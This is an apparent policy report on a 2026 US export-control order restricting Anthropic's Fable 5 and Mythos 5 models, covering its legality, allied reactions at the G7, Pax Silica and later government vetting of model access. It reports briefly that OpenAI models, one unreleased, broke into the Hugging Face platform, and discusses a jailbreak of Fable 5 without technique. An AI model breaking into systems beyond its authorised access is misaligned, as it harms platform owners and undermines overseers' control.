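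The uneven treatment of rival models supports this suspicion. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, but Axios had written in May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

There are good reasons to doubt that the order was only a punishment, though. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that the company had supplied the legal basis for the order itself and treated it as branding.

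The Korean telecommunications dispute suggests another motive for the order, which is worry about who Mythos 5's partners were. A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Worry about those partners would explain it, as would the NSA's push for controls before Fable 5 came out. The second letter is also consistent with this motive, since it restored access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions. If this was the main concern, the underlying problem was a disagreement over which foreign organizations to trust, and the jailbreak was the immediate trigger for the order.

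### How the order fits export law

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in listed countries such as China and Russia. Using these grounds against every foreign person is unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

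The best argument for applying the order worldwide is that anyone abroad might pass on what they learn from the model, so information could still reach China if only Chinese users were banned. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the remaining problem was information passing through third countries. But Americans can also pass on what they learn, and export law doesn't stop them from using the model. Lutnick didn't explain which intelligence use he feared or why allied users were likely to assist it.

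He also treated the model itself as the thing being exported, whereas the Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights. A license requirement for exporting "the models", read literally alongside BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on hosted software, would not have applied to ordinary users. Anthropic could have made that argument and kept serving those users. But officials had just told it to take the models down, and it would have faced criminal penalties if a court rejected the argument.

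Harvard Law Review suggests a different defense, which is that the EAR exempt any software that its owner has widely disseminated. This defense looks weak because Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 but never gave out copies of the model.

The order reached foreign staff inside the United States because Lutnick expressly included deemed exports. The deemed-export rule normally covers people like Anthropic's foreign researchers who handle weights. Applying it to a Canadian on a work visa who only typed prompts at another company assumes that an answer from the model releases the model itself, which is as doubtful here as it is for a user abroad.

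The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review took place. He said none was required because other departments don't sign off on "is informed" letters as they do on license applications. That is how BIS handles such letters in general, but it doesn't explain why the Act's procedure for emerging technologies did not apply.

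Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein found the framework at least plausible on its face. No court had to settle the disagreement that month, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after the first lawsuit.

### Could Anthropic have obeyed a narrower order?

Several narrower orders were available, and Anthropic could have obeyed at least three of them without shutting out its American customers.

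A control on weights alone would have required the company to keep some of its foreign employees from accessing certain files. It would not have affected customers, but it would not have addressed a jailbreak either.

Commerce could have restricted access by country, which Anthropic could probably have implemented within hours. Some users would have disguised their location, but Americans and foreigners living in the United States would have kept access to both models. Commerce could also have exempted allied countries, which would have fit the order's stated concern with Chinese and Russian intelligence much better.

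For Mythos 5, the simplest choice was a list of approved organizations. Anthropic already knew all its Glasswing customers, so it could have complied on June 12 by cutting off any that the government named. The June 26 letter also used a list, but of organizations that could regain access. It exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to check employees' nationalities.

Fable 5 was a harder case. If officials believed that its safeguards had failed, they needed the safeguards repaired or the model withdrawn for everyone, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. Export law doesn't allow Commerce to order a product off the American market, but a nationality rule that the company couldn't apply had the same effect. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* similarly says that the order reached foreigners most likely because export control was the only legal tool immediately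 available, and that nobody was aiming to cut Europe off. This seems right about Fable 5 but is less convincing about Mythos 5, because officials could tell its foreign customers from its American ones and did so once they eased the order.

### What users abroad lost

The best-documented case is Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It had been using Fable 5, and on June 23 it sued the government in Washington over losing access (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Detailed accounts of what particular allied companies lost are scarce, and foreign customers had little prospect of relief in a US court.

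One reason is that Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for many businesses to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its strongest public model before Fable 5. So did GPT-5.5 and other companies' models. A software team in Lyon that had switched to Fable 5 on Wednesday could switch back on Saturday. However, Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check data-handling rules and promises to customers before rerouting work.

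Defenders of critical systems lost more. Axios wrote that the shutdown "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, and CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argued that a measure meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. Neither quantified the harm. But the 18-day pause in the search for flaws probably did less damage than the size of the program suggests. The wording of Lutnick's letter did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing partners abroad may have been able to use Mythos Preview instead. Fixing flaws was also slower than finding them. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September developers had fixed less than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos had found.

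For the first two weeks, allies were no worse off than Americans. That changed on June 26, when American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign governments and companies had no date for regaining theirs. A European power company might run the same software as an American one, but only the American company could now search it for flaws with the best available tool.

### What outlived the order

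In the June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models" (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic failed to do these things or circumstances changed.

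Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. Before it broadly releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give US agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help test them. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, share intelligence on attackers before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. All of these commitments were to the American government. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but the settlement did not guarantee that AISI would test the next model.

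The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. They would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. Allied governments could also use such a scale, which might help them argue the next case with Washington using the same criteria.

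The executive order's framework is still formally voluntary. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that BIS could restrict the spread of models whose makers stayed outside the framework, and that the industry now knew this. An AI company deciding whether to show the government a new model therefore has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

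It is unclear when foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. On June 30, after the controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the wider group of Glasswing partners, domestic and international. An update on July 1 announced that access to both models "is now restored" but named no foreign partner, so the Japanese banks and ENISA may have regained access that day or weeks later. While the order was in force, a foreign partner could at least have asked Anthropic to apply for a license to serve it. After June 30 no license was required, and a partner still waiting had no formal way to challenge the understanding between Anthropic and the government on which its access depended.

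## How allied governments responded, June to October 2026

Allied governments could ask Washington for access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offer something in return, or start reducing their dependence. In June they mostly asked for access and got very little. They could not order delivery, as France did in 1982 when it made a company on its soil ship compressors despite the US pipeline sanctions, because an American company ran the models and nobody abroad held a copy.

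### The first weekend

The European Commission's first statement was mild. Its spokesman for tech sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026)). He accepted that Washington might restrict a dangerous model and objected only to its treating Europeans like everyone else. By June 17 he was blunter, telling Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe."

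Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government privately asked the US for a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies. A US administration official called an exemption for any country, even a close ally, "completely illogical" and said the US was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users worldwide (The Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

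The official's argument made sense if the problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, since a criminal in the UK could exploit it as easily as one elsewhere. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials also indicated they would more likely lift the ban for the whole world at once. They did that with Fable 5 but not with Mythos 5.

Politicians outside government were more outspoken. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quoted Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". It also quoted Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, who complained that a foreign government had switched off a model British researchers were studying. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia,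 Singapore and the UK (Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* observed that many of those who complained avoided mentioning the United States directly.

### The summit at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. The host, President Emmanuel Macron, had arranged a lunch about AI on the last day. The guests included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller companies such as France's Mistral.

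Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials now recognized the dangers of frontier models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he also said he had forcefully urged the US not to keep such models to itself. He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they cut off access like a light switch, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

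The conversation at the lunch seems to have been gentler. Asked whether the leaders had discussed the suspension of Anthropic's models, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered, "No, it wasn't addressed head-on" (Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026)). They had talked about how countries' supply chains depend on one another. AIChief's *World Leaders Want American AI, But Not Its US Kill Switch*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, both worried that the US might abruptly cut their countries off. Both accounts can be right if the leaders talked about dependence in general without discussing the Anthropic order.

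Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said it was "in our mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems are connected. Presumably she meant that an unrepaired flaw at a Frankfurt bank can also hurt a bank in New York. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the Americans and said the technology should be available to all countries, though he added that Europe needed to catch up (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

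Trump called the meeting "great" and said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine", but he announced no concessions. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quoted an interview in which he said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially".

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers frontier AI in one paragraph. In it, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI's risks and opportunities, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk more. The statement contains nothing about who may use the models. It calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a paragraph about energy prices and the Strait of Hormuz, so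 this was probably not a comment on the Anthropic order.

Macron announced a more ambitious plan, a "platform for cooperation and discussion" through which democracies would define standards for frontier models. Ministers were to work out the details in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for an international forum to set testing standards. Politico concluded from its interviews that the dispute might revive international efforts to keep AI in check, which had floundered since Trump's return to office. That is a reasonable argument in the order's favor. After the administration, which had mocked worries about AI safety, declared a commercial model too dangerous for foreigners to use, it was harder to dismiss shared tests as a European obsession.

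Mensch was wary, telling Politico that owning and enforcing standards is a good way for a company to become unassailable abroad, and that American companies tend to offer to set standards at home and then export them. He competes with those companies, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. But common standards alone would not have given any European access to Mythos 5.

### The "trusted partners" proposal

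The allies' one concrete proposal on access was to give a limited number of "trusted partners" the most advanced American models, exempting them from the ban on foreign nationals. Three diplomatic sources described the proposal in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), and one of them said that partners could be countries or companies. Delegates raised it at the summit's opening dinner on June 15, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron led further talks on the idea and discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

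The diplomats presented the scheme as a way to stay ahead of China. G7 countries would use the models to strengthen their cyber defenses, and the diplomats said anyone who wanted to keep China behind should "set up trusted partners to exchange innovations". They did not specify which models would qualify, who would vet the partners, or whether Washington could withdraw its approval.

It mattered whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. If France were a trusted partner, any French citizen could use the models, and the French government could hold Washington to a promise. But Anthropic would still have to check nationalities, and a Brazilian engineer at a Paris bank would still have no access. If the bank were the partner, Anthropic would only need to approve an account, as it already did for the companies in Project Glasswing. But Washington would then choose French banks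 and power companies one at a time, and the French government would have no claim of its own.

Public bodies that test models fit neither description, so a scheme would have had to name them separately. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that limits on foreign access also shut out other countries' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. It predicted that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a security gap between those with and without access.

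The G7 announced no such scheme. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)). He meant American companies and agencies, whereas the diplomats at Evian had meant foreign partners. Four days later he withdrew the order, which ended the ban and the need for exemptions. The allies regained public access to Fable 5 but still had no right to use the next model.

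In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) wrote in October that US controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the talks. The formal controls had loosened, because Commerce had lifted the only license requirement on a hosted model. But the administration had also begun to influence who could use other companies' new models, and foreigners had no agreed role in those decisions.

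The end of the order settled little for the EU, which was still seeking access to Mythos. It had lost the access that Anthropic offered in early June because of the order. By June 25 Brussels was holding talks with the White House as well as with Anthropic (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). On July 1, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls, Regnier was still looking forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic about Mythos. He said the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States that week to plan a regular technology dialogue, which was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier ruled out bargaining over the EU's laws.

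### Pax Silica

While the EU was asking for models, it was deciding whether to join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals and make members less dependent on China. Members sign a declaration, which the Commission describes as political and not legally binding. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Finland and Sweden had already joined.

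France was the most prominent opponent of Pax Silica. According to the same report, the French described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and as contrary to the EU's plans for technological sovereignty. There was also a practical worry about ASML's exports. Reiners writes that France lifted its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls. This was a concession, at least on paper, because the administration's AI Action Plan had recommended pressing allies to copy them.

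The EU joined at a ceremony at the State Department on June 23 (ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*), while the order still barred Europeans from both models. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also announced that they were joining, and the State Department expected 24 members by the end of that week. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, signed for the EU. Reiners reports that Viola mainly sought a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, but left without even an informal one.

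The EU therefore had an assurance that it would not have to impose certain controls on others, but no assurance about controls Washington might impose on it. The declaration was nonbinding, which makes the EU's willingness to sign easier to understand. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says that a European alternative to American models will take time to build, and that Europe needs the American ones for cybersecurity until then. A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they should join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

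By the end of the year, even the assurance on chips looked less solid. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterward that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination through dialogue. The bill was not yet law, so nobody had broken the promise to France, but an informal promise from the administration does not bind Congress.

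### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, made the fullest American argument against the allies' plans for independence in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He calls the idea that every country should have its own computers, data and AI models "backward and counterproductive". He names the United Nations as his target, but the argument applies equally well to the European Union.

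Helberg thinks countries compete the way companies do. A company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and earns almost nothing, while a company that makes something new has the market to itself. If forty governments each fund a national AI champion, he argues, the companies will all be too small to survive, and they will be rebuilding last year's model while American companies work on the next one. He recommends "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to create what does not yet exist.

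Helberg's main example is 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no national manufacturer of the core equipment and did not subsidize the creation of one. American companies bought the equipment from trusted allies and built the cloud services and AI that run over it. He presents Pax Silica as the same bargain among more countries, with one contributing computing power, another minerals, and others talent or capital. He argues that a country should own the knowledge its companies and institutions gain from using the technology, because any particular model "will be obsolete within the year".

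The economic half of Helberg's argument is strong. Few European countries could pay for a frontier model alone, as Lagodinsky implicitly concedes by proposing to pool computing power. But the 5G example depends on allies continuing to supply the equipment. An American network operator would have felt differently about relying on foreign radios if a foreign government had switched them off one Friday evening. Helberg never mentions the June order, and Reiners similarly complains that Helberg dismisses Europe's search for sovereignty without addressing the reasons for it.

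Reiners otherwise agrees with much of the American position. He considers the European fear of a "kill switch" overblown and the order a knee-jerk reaction. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would find a way that did less damage to America's most profitable companies. He proposes that Washington guarantee allies' access to American AI. Officials would give up little by doing so if they never intend to cut allies off, and their refusal to give even an informal guarantee in June suggests that they want to keep the option.

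### Allies outside Europe

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, objected openly. On his way to Evian he said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and the Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package on June 3. Both came before the order, so it can't have caused them, though it may have won them support. By October Canada and the EU were preparing a wider partnership, which Reiners sees partly as an attempt to strengthen their bargaining position.

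India stayed in Pax Silica despite Modi's worry about a sudden cutoff. Japan, South Korea and Australia, also members, seem to have made no comparable public protest. Japan's largest banks had asked the US Treasury Secretary for access to Mythos in May, and South Korea, a guest at Evian, endorsed the leaders' economic statement. The three governments' silence is only weak evidence that they approved of the order, because companies in all three countries were waiting for access that Washington could still delay. The governments may also have raised concerns privately, since Britain's request was private until the Telegraph reported it.

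The order gave no special treatment to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes arrangement. It applied to their citizens as it did to everyone else's. Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, noted that the order made no distinction for countries with intelligence-sharing or mutual defense pacts. DW cited the New York Times, which called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada or Britain from using the models. The order did not include a test of trust, which close intelligence partners might have expected to pass.

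No allied government seems to have endorsed the order outright. Macron called the recognition of danger a "good thing", not the ban. The closest thing to support came from a businessman, Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn. He said American officials had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' hacking abilities. The United Arab Emirates, a US partner but not a treaty ally, accepted the need for controls but wanted a say in them. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Šefčovič made almost the same distinction about chips five months later.

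The protests had few practical consequences that summer. The governments that complained kept negotiating, and several joined an American initiative within two weeks of the order. None is known to have retaliated against American companies or withdrawn from joint work because of the order.

### China's offer

On June 17, as the summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China was speeding up its plans for a global body for AI cooperation that any country could join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this with the G7's talk of limiting access to trusted partners. The timing helped China, because the US had just shown that even its closest allies could lose access to a model within an evening.

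The offer had little visible effect on those allies. Leaders at the Evian lunch had repeatedly mentioned China as the competitor they had to beat, and the EU joined Pax Silica six days after Wang spoke. European governments were also becoming more suspicious of Chinese technology. By October, French and German leaders were pushing for a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods.

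Chinese models may attract Europeans more than Chinese diplomacy does. Reiners worries about the appeal in Europe of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which are much cheaper to run than American models and, in his view, perform comparably. These models are open-weight, so a European company can keep a copy that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off, without its government joining any organization. As of October 23, the Commission said it had not received a formal invitation to the Chinese organization (EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026)).

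## US approval of who may use new models, from June 2026

On June 25, 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Unlike the Commerce Department's order, which still barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 at the time, this was only a request, so there was no license to apply for.

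### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do since before the order against Anthropic. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview phase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions as severe as customer-by-customer approval and a launch limit of around 20 partners (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

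OpenAI's public wording was softer than Altman's memo. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on June 26, says the preview is for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This describes informing the government, and leaves out the approval that the memo described. In the same post, OpenAI objects that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "cyber defenders, and global partners", and opposes making it the long-term default.

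A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

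OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. It was much less disruptive for users abroad than the June 12 order because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and the reported request did not single out foreigners, so companies off the list waited equally long in the US and abroad.

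The 13-day wait still mattered to defenders. Banks on the list could use GPT-5.6 to search their own software for flaws before attackers had the model, while other banks got it on the same day as the attackers. OpenAI did not name its partners, so it is unclear whether they included any foreign banks.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

OpenAI had Daybreak, a counterpart to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for its cybersecurity model. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 17, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which organizations could use the newest models. One said future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners.

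Anthropic had consulted US security agencies about Glasswing partners in the spring, and had already had a dispute with officials over about 50 additions to an approved list. CNBC therefore overstated the change at Anthropic when it wrote that the companies had decided for themselves who could use new models until June.

A White House official denied that the White House approves model releases. The official told CNBC that companies take part in the government's tests and meetings on a "voluntary" basis and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

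CNBC's report also linked the new approvals to Gold Eagle, which the administration had launched three days earlier as a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury Department houses it, and the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security support it. Companies and agencies send in the flaws they find. Staff check that each flaw is real and that nobody is already working on it, and then engineers from industry and government decide which to fix first. A senior official said the search for flaws would use closed models such as Mythos (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

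None of this requires the government to choose a model's users. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) does not mention approving access, and K&L Gates' law firm guide *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse leaves the separate process for reviewing new models unchanged. The claim that Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies may use new models comes from only one anonymous source, who spoke to CNBC.

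Officials probably do approve partners, though the evidence that Gold Eagle is the office that does it is weaker. Altman described such approval in his memo, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was coordinating with the government on wider access for Glasswing partners.

The White House calls the process voluntary, and legally it is. The executive order of June 2 cannot be the basis for a mandatory license for new models, and no known statute forced OpenAI to agree. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best models, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that his agency could restrict models whose makers stayed outside the process. HSF Kramer advised companies that staying out carries significant risk, because the government can impose export controls at the last minute.

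*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

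Informal review also has advantages. If officials find a problem before launch, they can ask for a repair without taking a product away from people who already rely on it, as they did with Fable 5. Formal licensing would protect better against arbitrary decisions, but BIS could write a license rule that excludes foreigners altogether.

### The framework nobody outside can read

At an August 4 meeting, the White House showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia the framework for reviewing new models that the June 2 order had called for. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the companies agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only through people who attended or were briefed by officials.

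Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers a model if it is closed (its maker has not published the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials asked developers to submit versions as close to the finished product as possible for a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

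Nolan infers that the limit on employees would apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address a weakness in earlier proposals, which mostly ignored what companies do with a model before releasing it. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The decision to review only closed models has a practical basis, since the government can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and Chinese developers probably wouldn't submit theirs. But the review leaves out the models that worry Washington most. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would ignore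 American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

American makers of open models disagree about whether being exempt from the review helps them. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exemption may not last. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the review to open models, according to *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

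Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing. National security is a sound reason to keep the test questions secret, since attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability what to look for, and developers could learn what to train on. It does not justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that generally favors lighter regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

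Allies have a particular interest in the missing text. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a "trusted partner", the framework's term for an organization that gets a model before the public does. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

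### What a bank in Frankfurt would have to do

Suppose a German bank wants early access to the next powerful model so it can fix its systems before the public release. The table shows how much the bank could learn in advance about the approval process.

| Step | On the public record | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model falls under the framework | The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test | The threshold, and whether anyone tells outsiders |
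| Check that foreigners qualify | Nothing | Whether foreign companies or governments are eligible |
| Apply | Anthropic sets security requirements for its partners | Any application to the government, and its criteria |
| Win approval | The developer and the government choose partners together | Which official decides, on what grounds and how quickly |
| Start using the model | The government may have it for up to 30 days first | Whether foreign partners start when American ones do |
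| Contest a refusal or removal | Nothing | Whether the bank can get reasons or an appeal |

Even American companies struggled with the third and fourth steps. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership in the program possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

In practice the bank would write to Anthropic or OpenAI and ask its own government to raise the request with the US government. Japan's largest banks did much the same in May, when they took their request to the US Treasury Secretary. A large bank from a G7 country can get such a meeting, but a regional hospital group or a Baltic power company would find it harder.

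Approval might also come with conditions. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that officials may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and commit to continuing collaboration. An American utility might accept that easily, but a German ministry would have to consider whether it wanted the US government to know which of its systems were weak.

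### Foreign organizations on and off the lists

Some foreign bodies got access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July with key cyber safeguards switched off; the administration had at some point asked developers not to give AISI new models before release, but officials had dropped that request by October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber by July 1 but was still asking for Mythos. After Lutnick lifted the order, Anthropic and the administration continued the Glasswing expansion that the company had announced in early June, according to Axios.

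The clearest case of a user losing access is a global telecommunications firm that Anthropic cut off at the government's request before the June order. The order delayed access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was about to get Mythos.

This short list is weak evidence of how often officials turn allies down. Under a formal license system, someone can count the applications and denials, as the Commerce Department did for encryption in 1999. Under the partner lists, a bank that is never invited has no denial to show its government.

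It is also unclear whether foreign users received later models, such as GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, at the same time as Americans. By then Commerce had withdrawn its only license requirement for a hosted model, so export law would not have required a delay. Officials could still have asked a company to make foreign partners wait, and neither the officials nor the company would have had to announce it.

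### Michael on export controls as a lever

In October, The Information asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether export controls were an appropriate way to make AI companies cooperate. He said they were, and added that the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael handles the government's relationship with the companies and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

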